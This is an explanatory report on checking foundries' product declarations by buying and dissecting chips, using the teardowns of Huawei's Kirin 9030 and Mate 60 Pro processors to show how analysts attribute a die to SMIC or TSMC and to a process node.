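# Buying and dissecting chips on the open market to check what foundries declare

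## What a foundry declares and what a finished chip can show

Market sampling means buying finished products through ordinary or second-hand trade to inspect them. For computer chips, it lets outsiders check the statements of a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the most advanced one in China. The buyer opens a chip, images its layers under a microscope, and infers from the structures which foundry made it and on which node, or generation of manufacturing process. Commercial laboratories have sold this kind of analysis for decades. Since 2022 it has also become an important public source of information about which chips Huawei, the Chinese electronics company under US export restrictions, can still obtain and from whom.

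Suppose a government limits the production of AI accelerators, chips built for the large matrix calculations used in training and running AI. Every foundry must file a product declaration stating which chips it made, how many, for whom and on which node. One foundry reports making a million phone processors. An inspector without access to the fab (the factory) wants to know whether the dies, the individual pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, were really accelerators.

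Counting wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes its dies, would not show whether the foundry had made phone processors or data-centre accelerators. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor covers about 140 mm², according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A million of these dies take up 140 million mm², or roughly 2,000 standard 300 mm wafers. The same area would hold 200,000 accelerator dies of 700 mm² each, though in practice the foundry would get fewer, because large dies lose more area to wafer edges and defects. The loss could be severe on SMIC's N+3 node, which produces the Kirin 9030. TechInsights, a chip-analysis company whose teardowns supply much of the public evidence on Huawei's chips, predicts low yields on N+3 for the much larger dies that data centres use (*Can China even build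 data center AI chips?*, 2026).

### From design to sale

The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* divides the supply chain into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Someone makes a declaration at each stage.

A chip designer such as Nvidia or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon sends the foundry a layout and states what the product is and how it performs. The foundry relies on that statement to decide whether an export control applies to the order. It then builds the circuit on wafers through photolithography, etching and deposition. The foundry knows best which node it used and how many wafers it ran, so governments rely on it for reports, as the US does in its 2025 rule on foundries.

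After that the dies may leave the foundry's hands. Some foundries package their own dies, and others send them to an OSAT, an outside company that packages and tests them. A package may hold one die or several. In most AI accelerators it also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor. The packaging company therefore sees what the die has become part of, which the foundry may never see, and can attest to that separately. A manufacturer then mounts the package in a phone or on a server card and sells it. An outside buyer can get a specimen only at this point. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the production process at four to six months and more than 500 stages.

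### Who might deceive whom

A designer may deceive the foundry. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, describes a customer that orders a die with a transistor count just below the level at which the foundry has to ask questions. The customer then hires an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) to build that die into a packaged product that exceeds the permitted performance. The foundry may be unable to find out, because its contract can forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file is a poor guide to performance anyway. The customer can also hide its identity. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, TSMC-made chips reached Huawei through shell companies and intermediary design firms,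 reportedly through an order from the Chinese designer Sophgo.

Sources disagree on how completely a designer can fool a foundry. heise online's *Surprise*, a German news report on a TSMC-made die in a Huawei accelerator card, asserts that nobody could order chips from TSMC without TSMC realising what it was producing. It argues that a Huawei accelerator would need extensive redesign before TSMC failed to connect it with the earlier Huawei accelerator TSMC had made. The US agency is more willing to believe that a foundry could be unaware. Both positions have some merit. A foundry must have the layout to make the chip, so it can find large repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits and connections for HBM. But it cannot tell from the layout who the final buyer is or what an OSAT will later add. How far ignorance excuses a foundry therefore depends largely on whether it examined the layout.

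The foundry may also deceive the inspector, and under a production limit this is the greater worry. The US rule relies on the foundry to report on its customers. It favours node as a criterion partly because a foundry can verify its own node immediately, but that doesn't help an inspector who suspects the foundry. A foundry could declare accelerators as phone processors, report an older node, or leave out a production run. It might do so for profit or under orders. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government is making SMIC license two of its most advanced processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong. A government that can do this could presumably also make a foundry misreport its output. The designer and the OSAT would then probably file matching paperwork, and comparing their records with the foundry's would reveal no discrepancy. The finished chip would still carry physical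 traces of how the foundry made it.

A die's physical traces cannot show whether the foundry lied or was itself deceived, because the die looks the same either way. When TechInsights traced the Huawei accelerator to TSMC, heise online listed three explanations: Huawei had used stock from before September 2020, when TSMC had to stop supplying it; TSMC was still making the chips, directly or through a third party; or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's technology more closely than expected. Better microscopy could rule out copying, but investigators needed dates and order records to distinguish old stock from a later order.

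### Four claims in one declaration

An entry in a product declaration can contain four claims, and a specimen bears on them very unequally.

1. Who made the die: a specimen usually shows whose manufacturing process produced it, if the laboratory knows that process from other chips.
2. On which node: this is the easiest claim to test, because the dimensions that distinguish one node from another are there to measure.
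3. What the die does: an image of its functional blocks will normally separate a phone processor from an accelerator, though it gives only a rough idea of performance.
4. How many the foundry made: a specimen says nothing direct about this.

TechInsights' work on the Mate 60 Pro, a Huawei phone of 2023, shows how analysts identify a chip's maker and process node. TechInsights attributed the phone's processor to SMIC from identifying features on the die. It then found dimensions too small for SMIC's 14 nm node and larger than those it had seen on 5 nm chips, and after further measurements it settled on 7 nm. Node names are labels, and no part of a "7 nm" transistor need measure 7 nm, so analysts compare real distances, chiefly the gate pitch (from one transistor gate to the next) and the cell height (the height of a row of logic circuits). Together with the materials and layout habits, these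 distances form a process fingerprint. The licence to Hua Hong may weaken this method, because if two companies run the same process, a fingerprint could identify the process without showing which company made the chip.

To work out what a die is for, an analyst looks at its floorplan, the arrangement of processor cores, memory and interfaces. The presence of AI circuitry is weak evidence that a chip is an AI accelerator. The Kirin 9030, a phone chip, has a neural processing unit, a block for AI calculations, and Huawei uses the Ascend name for both this block and its data-centre accelerators. But the block shares the die with general-purpose cores, a graphics processor and large caches, and the memory on top of the chip is ordinary phone memory. An accelerator gives far more of its area to arithmetic and usually has connections for HBM. Finer details are harder to determine. Ahmad and Wagner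 could not tell from the die image alone whether Huawei had changed the design of the smallest processor cores, and they relied on performance tests to argue that it had.

Dissecting chips is a poor way to check how many a foundry made, and buying more phones does not help. Suppose that the foundry in the example made 800,000 phone processors and used the remaining wafers for accelerators. Every phone on sale would still contain a phone processor, as declared. The inspector would learn of the deception only by finding an accelerator somewhere else and tracing it to that foundry. One such accelerator would be enough to disprove a declaration that the foundry made none. If the foundry declared 50,000 and made 90,000, however, the find would show very little, because the accelerator could be one of those declared. To detect the extra 40,000, the inspector would need sales figures, serial numbers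 or some other count from outside the laboratory.

### Who opens chips, and for whom

A teardown dismantles a product to identify its parts and, for a die, its structure and maker. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, a 2009 survey by Torrance and James, specialists at the Canadian laboratory Chipworks, distinguishes several depths of work. A product teardown lists the components. System-level analysis studies how they operate together. Process analysis examines the structure and materials of a die to establish how its maker built it, mostly from cross-sections, which are thin vertical slices viewed in an electron microscope. In circuit extraction, the deepest level, the laboratory removes the die's layers one at a time (delayering), images each, and reconstructs the circuit diagram. An inspector checking a chip's maker and node needs process analysis. A floorplan image is often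 enough to check the chip's function, without tracing every wire.

Process analysis also requires a reference die, a die of known origin to compare with the unknown one. When SemiAnalysis examined the Kirin 9030, its reference for TSMC's N6 node was the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. Anyone can buy such a reference for a node in commercial use, but there may be none for a new or secret node.

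US law permits buying and dissecting chips to check what foundries declare. Torrance and James cite the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which allows reverse engineering for teaching, analysis and evaluation, and note similar laws in Japan and the European Union.

TechInsights has long been the dominant commercial laboratory. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis announced a rival laboratory in Oregon and accused TechInsights of underinvesting in equipment, though that is a competitor's opinion. Independent enthusiasts also contribute. SemiAnalysis studied the Kirin 9030's predecessor from an image by a die photographer known as Kurnal, without opening the chip itself, and the hardware news site Notebookcheck drew attention to an X user's annotated image of the Kirin 9030. Government laboratories are harder to describe because little of their work is public. Torrance and James count Cold War paranoia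 among the historical motives for reverse engineering, and mention the need to replace obsolete parts in military systems. The public findings about Huawei's processors came from commercial firms.

Those firms grew up serving commercial customers, not arms control or export enforcement. Torrance and James describe two groups of customers, manufacturers that want technical information for product development or benchmarking, and lawyers, patent departments and licensing companies that want evidence about patents. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, says chip makers also use the laboratories to test the quality of their own products and trace the causes of failures. In the Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*, a TechInsights executive said that a chip maker studying a rival's product is no different from Ford buying the latest GMC or Chevrolet. He said companies such as Intel and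 Qualcomm could do the work themselves but usually prefer to leave it to others.

A patent lawyer needs one infringing specimen and a competitor needs one good description, so the laboratories have become very good at learning from a single chip. Neither customer has much reason to pay for opening the next thousand to see whether they match. The laboratories also choose products according to demand. TechInsights' *Patent investigations are complicated* advertises teardowns of hundreds of "high-volume" products a year, and an older company profile carried by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, gives more than 750 products and 2,000 chips. Such a programme will cover popular phones well, but it may never include a server card with a handful of buyers unless a client asks. SemiAnalysis, however, says that its new laboratory concentrates on data-centre hardware for its major clients.

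### Cost, detection lag and coverage

Cost is one of three measures that help to judge whether sampling could work as a check on foundries. It is what the inspector pays to buy a specimen and have a laboratory analyse it, including any reference dies the laboratory lacks. It can be low where a commercial firm has already done the work. TechInsights, for example, took a Kirin 9030 Pro from a Mate 80 Pro Max phone and published a floorplan analysis of the chip in January 2026, which it sells to subscribers.

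Detection lag is the time between the first misdeclared production and its discovery. Laboratory work can be a small part of it. TechInsights announced its first conclusions on the Mate 60 Pro after 24 hours of analysis, whereas a chip spends months in fabrication and packaging before anyone can buy it. The inspector must then notice the product and obtain one, which can take a long time if the seller avoids publicity.

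Coverage is the share of a foundry's output that a buyer of samples could obtain. It depends on how products reach their users, so buying more of what is already on sale does not raise it. Coverage is high for a flagship phone that anyone can order, much lower for accelerators that go straight from the manufacturer to a few data-centre operators, and zero for a chip that never leaves a state's own facilities. The Atlas 300T A2, the Huawei card with the TSMC-made die, was one of the harder products to obtain. According to heise online, Huawei published no official documentation for it and had reportedly been selling such systems to large Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu since 2022. TechInsights still managed to buy one.

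## The Kirin 9030: how a die is opened, measured and assigned to a foundry and node

The Kirin 9030 was far easier to buy than the Atlas card, because Huawei sells it inside its Mate 80 phones. After the phones appeared in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether the processor was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of N+2, SMIC's existing 7 nm-class node. SMIC had published no roadmap that settled the question. In *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), TechInsights concluded from the die's structure and dimensions that SMIC had used a newer process, N+3. TechInsights keeps most of its measurements for subscribers. Ahmad and Wagner, who examined the chip for SemiAnalysis, published many of theirs in June 2026, along with the same measurements from a TSMC die. Readers can therefore follow their reasoning from the phone to the foundry.

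### From the phone to the bare die

Almost every step destroys a little more of the specimen, so a laboratory starts with X-ray computed tomography, which leaves the chip whole. This technique combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model of the package. From top to bottom, the Kirin 9030's package contains memory, a thin sheet of wiring, the processor, and a base that connects to the phone's circuit board. Ahmad and Wagner used X-rays to estimate the size of the memory dies in a package from CXMT, a Chinese memory manufacturer, and the size was consistent with the known storage density of CXMT's G4 process.

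X-rays of this kind cannot resolve the transistors in the processor. USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) describes a finer technique that produces 3-D images of a chip's circuits. Its developers claim that signature features in the images show how and where the chip was made. Such a method would leave the chip intact, but both laboratories that examined the Kirin 9030 still had to cut it open.

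Next the laboratory takes the stack apart and reads the manufacturers' markings on the pieces. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung's mark on the memory in one phone and identified the memory as a part that Samsung makes on its 1a node. CXMT packaged the memory in another phone in week 45 of 2025 (early November), so that phone was assembled no earlier. Markings are weaker evidence about the processor. TechInsights lists the package and the die under the HiSilicon designation Hi36D0-GFCV100, which identifies the designer and the product but not the foundry. A false mark is also the easiest way to mislead an inspector, because it requires no change to the chip.

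An inspector who opens only one phone can miss a memory supplier. Some of the 16 GB Pro Max phones that Ahmad and Wagner obtained had CXMT memory, and others had Samsung memory. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes the device as fully manufactured in China, which presumably refers to the processor and not the Samsung memory.

To reach the bare die, the laboratory has to remove the processor's package. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual methods. Acid dissolves most plastic packages, some covers come off mechanically, and a package with several dies under a metal lid may need milling. Removing the package destroys the connections that let the chip run, so a laboratory that also wants to test the chip's speed or power consumption has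 to do so first or keep a second phone.

The transistors on the bare die sit beneath a stack of metal wiring, which in the Kirin 9030 has 14 layers. The laboratory removes these layers with liquid chemicals, grinding or ion beams. It has to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, because a small overshoot damages the layer below. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, TechInsights lapped its specimen, meaning it ground the die down evenly. Removing a layer destroys it, so anyone who wants to trace the circuit must first image each layer completely, which is a much larger job.

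A photograph of the die shows its floorplan and gives a first estimate of the node. Ahmad and Wagner compared their photograph of the Kirin 9030 with an enthusiast's photograph of the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2. The middle-sized processor cores had almost the same design in both chips but took up about 22% less area in the 9030. A 128 KiB block of cache memory shrank by 18%, from 0.0477 to 0.0392 mm². A reduction of about a fifth in a block whose design hasn't changed suggests a denser process, although better layout can account for some of it. The laboratory has to measure individual transistors to separate the two effects.

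The laboratory cuts a cross-section through all the layers, which destroys the die around the cut. Karadağ and colleagues note that laboratories often sacrifice one specimen this way at the start, because the cut shows each layer's thickness and material, and therefore how to remove that layer from the next specimen. A scanning electron microscope can image the cut surface. For the finest structures, Ahmad and Wagner used a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice.

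The laboratory cut slices in two directions because the structures on a die run at right angles to one another. A "fin-cut" exposes the ends of the transistor fins, the height of the logic cells and the even-numbered layers of wiring. A "gate-cut", perpendicular to it, exposes the spacing of the gates (the gate pitch) and the odd-numbered layers. The laboratory needs both slices to calculate density, which depends on cell height and gate pitch.

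A slice can also land in the wrong place. While looking for logic circuits in the graphics processor, Ahmad and Wagner found rows with three fins of one type and five of the other, which made no sense for ordinary logic. They then mapped the materials with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, in which the electron beam makes each element emit X-rays at its own energies. The map showed that they had cut into the SRAM, the on-chip memory, next to the circuits they were aiming for. An analyst who relied on the image alone might have reported a new kind of SMIC logic cell.

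### The dimensions of a process

In a transistor of this generation, current flows through a thin upright ridge of silicon called a fin, and a gate that crosses over the fin switches the current on and off. The fin pitch is the distance from one fin to the next, and the gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next.

Designers build circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that share the same height, called the cell height. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, so the cell height and gate pitch together fix the area of every cell. The metal pitch is the spacing of the wires in one wiring layer. Engineers number the layers upwards from M0, which lies just above the transistors and connects points within a cell. The wires in M1 run at right angles to those in M0, and M2 is the first layer that carries signals between cells.

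Ahmad and Wagner put the Helio G99, their reference die for TSMC's N6, through the same procedure. Their figures compare as follows. The N6 value for M1 follows from the gate pitch, since N6 has one M1 wire per gate.

| Feature | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Lowest metal pitch (M0) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
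| M1 pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M1 wires to gates | 3:2 | 1:1 |
| M2 pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
| Fins per transistor | 2 | 2 |
| Fin height to width | about 9.5:1 | 7.8:1 |
| Position of the gate contact | over the active transistor | to one side |
| Calculated density | 113.4 million/mm² | 107.7 million/mm² |

The headline of the SemiAnalysis study was about the M0 pitch, which at 32.5 nm is smaller than the 36 nm in Intel's newest processors. Those processors come from a far more advanced node, and Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison cherry-picked. M0 is one layer of many, and other layers and design rules can keep a chip from benefiting from a smaller M0 pitch. A single dimension is therefore a poor basis for ranking or identifying processes.

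### Calculating the density

Transistor density is the most common summary of a node. The published densities for both chips are calculated from gate pitch and cell height, not from a count of transistors, using a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel revived in 2017.

Bohr, in *Let’s clear up the node naming mess*, argued that dividing a chip's transistor count by its area is meaningless, because the result depends on how much cache the designer included and how fast the chip is supposed to run. He proposed taking two cells that occur in every design, a very small one (a NAND gate with two inputs) and a large one (a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit), and averaging their densities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

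density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND ÷ area of NAND) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop ÷ area of flip-flop)

Suppose the NAND gate has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide, and the flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide. Both are one cell height tall. With gate pitch G and cell height H in micrometres, the areas are 3 × G × H and 19 × G × H, and the formula becomes

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (G × H) ≈ 1.474 ÷ (G × H) million transistors per mm².

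This gives 1.474 ÷ (0.057 × 0.228) = 113.4 for N+3 and 1.474 ÷ (0.057 × 0.240) = 107.7 for N6. Both match the figures that Ahmad and Wagner published.

The constant 1.474 is inferred from those cell widths and transistor counts, not published. Jones (2018), in *Leading Edge Logic Comparison*, confirms the widths of 3 and 19 gate pitches for processes that separate neighbouring cells as compactly as N+3 and N6 do. But he counts 36 transistors in the flip-flop, which would raise the two densities to 119.9 and 113.9. The count of 32 fits better because it also reproduces the densities that Ahmad and Wagner project for two possible successors to N+3, 137.8 and 163.6. WikiChip's *MTr/mm²* provides an independent example, Intel's 10 nm process, with a gate pitch of 54 nm, a cell height of 272 nm and a density of 100.76. Those figures imply a similar constant, 1.480.

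Because analysts count the flip-flop's transistors differently, densities from two sources can differ by 5% or 6% even when the dimensions agree, which is as large as the gap between N+3 and N6. An inspector comparing a published density with a declared one would first have to check that both came from the same version of the formula.

Small errors in gate pitch could also erase the 5% density gap. The two gate pitches are equal, so the gap comes entirely from the 12 nm difference in cell height. If the true gate pitch were 1.5 nm larger on N+3 and 1.5 nm smaller on N6, the two densities would be practically the same. Density can show that the Kirin 9030 belongs to the same class as N6, but it can't reliably show which of the two foundries made the chip.

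### Building a fingerprint

The two dies also differ in their ratio of M1 wires to gates. On N+3, three M1 wires fit in the width of two gates (3 × 38 = 2 × 57 = 114 nm), while N6 has one wire per gate. A measuring error of a nanometre or two is too small to confuse the two patterns. The extra wires give SMIC more routing flexibility but complicate the layout. A foundry could not easily change the ratio to disguise a chip, because its standard cells depend on that ratio.

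The position of the gate contact, the small plug that connects a gate to the wiring above, is another either-or feature. SMIC puts it directly over the active part of the transistor, which reduces the cell height, while TSMC's N6 puts it to one side. Fin shape differs by degree. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's fins are taller, narrower and less rounded at the top than N6's, with an estimated radius of about 2 nm against 2.8 nm.

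The spacing of repeated structures can also reveal how the foundry printed them. SMIC has no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, so for the finest layers it prints coarse lines with older equipment and then multiplies them. It coats the sides of each line and removes the line, which leaves two in its place, and a second round makes four. Ahmad and Wagner found that lines 128 nm apart, multiplied by four to give a 32 nm grid across the whole die, could explain N+3's fins in both the processor cores and the SRAM. This is simpler than the unusual starting pattern, with two alternating spacings, that could have explained the fins in the cores alone. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* extends this kind of reconstruction to the complete set of lithography masks.

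A process fingerprint combines many such features because most of them occur at more than one foundry. For example, Ahmad and Wagner report that TSMC has used the 3:2 ratio on N7+, its N5 family and one version of N3, and that Intel and Samsung have used it on nodes of their own. The ratio therefore rules out N6 for the Kirin 9030, but it doesn't rule out TSMC. Huawei was the only customer for N7+ before losing access to TSMC in 2020, so an N7+ die would have been a useful second reference.

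The better evidence that SMIC made the chip is its resemblance to SMIC's previous node, N+2, which has the same 3:2 ratio and 44 nm pitch on M3. The pitches of the two topmost layers, 1,920 and 4,600 nm, also match, although those could reflect Huawei's design habits as much as SMIC's process. The processor cores belong to a family that Huawei introduced after TSMC stopped supplying the company, which rules out old stock but not a later order under a false name. The comparison with N+2 depends on TechInsights' 2023 attribution of that node to SMIC, based on the Mate 60 Pro. If that attribution were wrong, the attribution of N+3 would probably be wrong as well.

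A faithful copy of another foundry's process would undermine fingerprints altogether, and heise online repeats a claim that SMIC's N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's N7. The dimensions suggest that the copying was at most partial. The percentages Ahmad and Wagner give imply that N+2 has a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. The figures for N6, which kept the pitches of N7, are 57 nm and 240 nm. The M0 pitch of about 40 nm does match. SMIC may have copied materials or manufacturing steps that these measurements would not reveal, but an analyst could still tell the dies apart.

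Some features also depend more on the customer than others. The process and its cells mostly determine the lowest layers of wiring, but the upper layers can differ considerably between two phone processors on the same node. The Helio G99, a small and cheap chip, already has very coarse wiring at M9, while the Kirin 9030 keeps fine wiring up to M11. An analyst could mistake this for a difference between TSMC and SMIC, when it comes from comparing a budget design with a flagship design.

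Cell height can be misleading in a similar way, so the laboratory has to compare cells of the same type. TSMC offers N6 customers a compact cell with two fins per transistor and a larger, faster one with three. Measuring the faster cells would have given a different height and a lower density for the same process. Ahmad and Wagner's comparison is fair because they measured the compact version in the Helio G99 and found only a compact version in the Kirin 9030.

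A laboratory therefore needs a reference die, and should measure it rather than rely on published numbers. The published fin pitch for N7's compact cells is generally 33 nm, and N6 should have inherited it, but Ahmad and Wagner consistently measured 34 nm. For M2 on N6 they measured about 43 nm where they expected 40, and suspected that sparse wiring in that area had inflated the figure. If they had compared their Kirin 9030 measurements with published values for N6, they could have mistaken errors of this size for differences between the foundries. Measuring both dies with the same equipment at least cancels out the errors the equipment makes on both. Lippmann, Ludwig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for counterfeit chips. They find that physical inspection and comparison with a "golden sample", a specimen known to be genuine, is the most effective way to identify major supply-chain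 threats.

Laboratories had no reference die for N+3 because SMIC does not sell an acknowledged N+3 chip. The first specimen of a new node therefore has to serve as the reference for later ones. If another N+3 die turns up in a server, a laboratory can compare it directly with the Kirin 9030, which should be easier than the original identification.

### How much a few slices can support

Ahmad and Wagner warn that they measured features under 10 nm from only a few cuts, and they treat the absolute numbers as approximate. Their figures for the rounding of the fins imply widths of about 5.4 nm on N+3 and 6.4 nm on N6, so the two foundries' fins differ by about 1 nm. They put more trust in the relative finding that the fins on N+3 are consistently narrower.

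The sample is also tiny compared with the die. One of their closest images is 321 nm wide, roughly one part in 37,000 of the Kirin 9030's width of about 12 mm. This matters little for gate pitch, because gates repeat at the same distance over large areas and an analyst can average over several of them. It matters more for claims that a die lacks something. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, but a faster type could exist in a region they did not cut.

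From N+2 to N+3, gate pitch times cell height fell by 18%, and the block of cache in the die photographs also shrank by 18%. An analyst can measure the cache without an electron microscope, and the matching figures make it unlikely that the slices came from an unrepresentative part of the die.

Cutting more cross-sections does not answer every question about the process. Ahmad and Wagner can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they decline to say from the cross-sections which layers of either chip a foundry printed with EUV. The evidence that SMIC works without EUV comes from export controls, which have kept the machines out of China. If a foundry had to declare its lithography equipment as well as its node, a teardown could show that the declared equipment was plausible, but it would be a weak test of whether the foundry had used something better.

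### Whether to call it 5, 6 or 7 nm

The sources agreed on the foundry but not on the node number. TechInsights described N+3 as an evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology and significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. heise online placed N+3 nearest to improved 7 nm processes such as TSMC's N7, and Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process with the density of N6.

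Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* placed N+3 between 7 and 5 nm, which fits the later figures. But it read too much into a TechInsights analyst's description of N+3 as a "scaled extension" of N+2, from which it inferred that the gate pitch and basic transistor geometry had not changed meaningfully. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner reported that gate pitch and cell height were both 9.5% smaller than on N+2.

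Comparing densities removes most of the disagreement. N+3 is about 5% denser than N6 and about 18% less dense than the 137.8 million transistors per mm² that Ahmad and Wagner consider on a par with TSMC's N5. To convert densities into node numbers, Jones plotted the advertised nodes of four manufacturers against their densities and fitted a curve, which gives any process a "standard node" regardless of its name. With his own count of 36 transistors per flip-flop, the curve gives 6.3 nm for N+3 and 6.5 nm for N6. The curve dates from 2018 and is based on older processes, so the decimals mean little, but "6 nm" describes N+3 better than 5 or 7.

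No measurement could have settled which node the chip belongs to, because node names are only labels. *The Node Is Nonsense* gives the example of Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011, which had gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide. A foundry could truthfully declare the Kirin 9030 a 7 nm product based on SMIC's process lineage, or defend declaring it 6 nm based on its density, and an inspector could hardly prove either declaration wrong. If the declaration had to state the gate pitch, cell height and lowest metal pitches, the inspector could buy a chip and check the numbers. Bohr similarly urged every chip maker to disclose density figures, adding that reverse-engineering firms could readily verify them.

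### How often such an attribution would be wrong

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis both assigned the Kirin 9030 to SMIC, which is stronger evidence than one laboratory's finding. But both already knew that TSMC could not legally supply Huawei and that SMIC had made the previous Kirin chips, and SemiAnalysis published half a year after TechInsights had announced its answer. We can therefore infer little from their agreement about how often a laboratory would misidentify an unmarked die from an unexpected source. To measure that, someone would have to give laboratories dies of known origin, conceal the origin from them, and count the mistakes.

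Researchers have run tests of that kind, mostly with electrical measurements instead of microscopy. The tests rely on the premise that two factories never produce exactly the same transistors and wires, even from the same design. *Electronic Forensic Techniques for Manufacturer Attribution*, by Helinski, Cole and colleagues, describes a test chip made at two factories, with one production lot from the first and two from the second. Each of the 159 working chips contained 512 small circuits for measuring resistance, capacitance and switching speed. Most types of circuit were useless individually. A simple threshold on the resistance of the metal wires, for example, assigned more than 40% of the chips to the wrong factory. A machine-learning classifier that combined all the measurements assigned 157 of the 159 chips correctly.

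That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The same classifier distinguished the two lots from the second factory with up to 98.8% accuracy. Because the first factory supplied only one lot, the classifier may have been recognizing the lot rather than the factory. The researchers also took their training and test chips from the same three lots, so they never tested the classifier on a new lot, as an inspector would have to. Helinski and colleagues acknowledge that with three lots the result could be due to chance, and that identifying a factory without a short list of two might be harder. Their method also needs special circuits in the chip, which a foundry trying to deceive an inspector would have no reason to include.

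Ahmadi and colleagues (2016), in *A machine learning approach to fab-of-origin attestation*, avoided the special circuits. They trained a classifier on measurements from a commercial 65 nm radio chip, which Texas Instruments made in two of its factories, to recognise chips from the approved factory and reject those from anywhere else. SMIC's licence to Hua Hong creates a similar problem, because the two companies' chips might differ only in small electrical ways. However, an inspector would need a set of chips known to come from SMIC. The test also applies to only one design, so each design that Hua Hong made for other customers would need a new test.

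Memory chips may be easier to attribute. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) proposes identifying a chip's manufacturer from small variations in its response times, without opening it and without samples from every other manufacturer. Electrical tests leave a chip intact and a machine can run them, so they could cover far more chips than microscopy. Helinski and colleagues needed about 13 minutes per chip for their full set of measurements. An inspector might test a large batch electrically and cut open only the chips that looked unusual.

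The evidence for the physical method is thinner. *Counterfeit Detection by Semiconductor Process Technology Inspection* (2023) reports a procedure much like the comparison of N+3 with N6. Software extracts features of the manufacturing process from images of a chip and measures how much they differ from those of the expected technology. It judged all seven samples correctly, but a method that failed on one chip in three would still do that about 6% of the time.

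The two electrical experiments used processes of 350 and 65 nm, many generations behind N+3. Karadağ and colleagues find the same lag throughout academic reverse engineering, and the gap to current nodes is widening. They also tried to reproduce the 30 papers in their survey that had published tools or data, and succeeded with seven. The commercial laboratories have far more experience with modern dies, and are very unlikely to mistake a chip like the Kirin 9030, with its 3:2 wiring and displaced gate contacts, for one made on N6. It is unknown how reliably they could distinguish chips from two factories that run the same process.

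## The Mate 60 Pro and the MinerVA miner: how long a teardown takes and what it costs

A laboratory that knows a foundry's earlier chips can attribute a new one quickly. In September 2023 TechInsights identified the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro as a SMIC 7 nm chip within about a week of the phone going on sale. SMIC's first known 7 nm chip was in a bitcoin miner, a machine that repeats one calculation to earn the digital currency, made by the Chinese company MinerVA. The first public report of that chip came about a year after the date MinerVA gave for mass production. TechInsights did the laboratory work in both cases, so most of the extra time probably passed before the MinerVA chip reached its laboratory.

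### A phone identified over a weekend

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in the last days of August 2023 with almost no publicity. Inquirer Business' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) includes a photograph of the Mate 60 in a Huawei store in Shenzhen on 30 August. TechInsights worked with the news agency Bloomberg to get a Pro, according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro confirmed to use Chinese made chips* (2023).

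Before the phone arrived, TechInsights' vice chair, Hutcheson, wrote in *Huawei Strikes Back* (2023) that at least one device was already on its way to the company's laboratory in Ottawa. He called the origin of the silicon the big unknown. In a second piece, also titled *Huawei Strikes Back*, he reported that the phone had arrived less than a week after it went on sale in China. TechInsights shared its findings with Reuters on Monday 4 September, according to the agency's *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023).

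TechInsights' claim to have analysed the phone in 24 hours comes from a promotional announcement, but these dates make it believable. Hutcheson's first article refers to September 2023 as the present. If he wrote it on 1 September or later, the phone's delivery, the laboratory work and the write-up all fit into about three days.

One early measurement tested the alternative explanation that Huawei was using up old stock. Its previous flagship processor, the Kirin 9000, came from TSMC's 5 nm process and measured 105 mm². The new Kirin 9000s measured 107 mm², according to TechInsights. If both dies were square, their sides would differ by about 0.1 mm, which is large under a microscope. The new chip was therefore probably not a leftover Kirin 9000, though its area doesn't show who made it. A less dense process would normally need a larger die for the same circuits, and Huawei seems to have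 kept the size down partly by removing some circuits. Ahmad and Wagner note that the Kirin 9000 had three AI cores and the chips made on SMIC's N+2 process had two, likely to save area.

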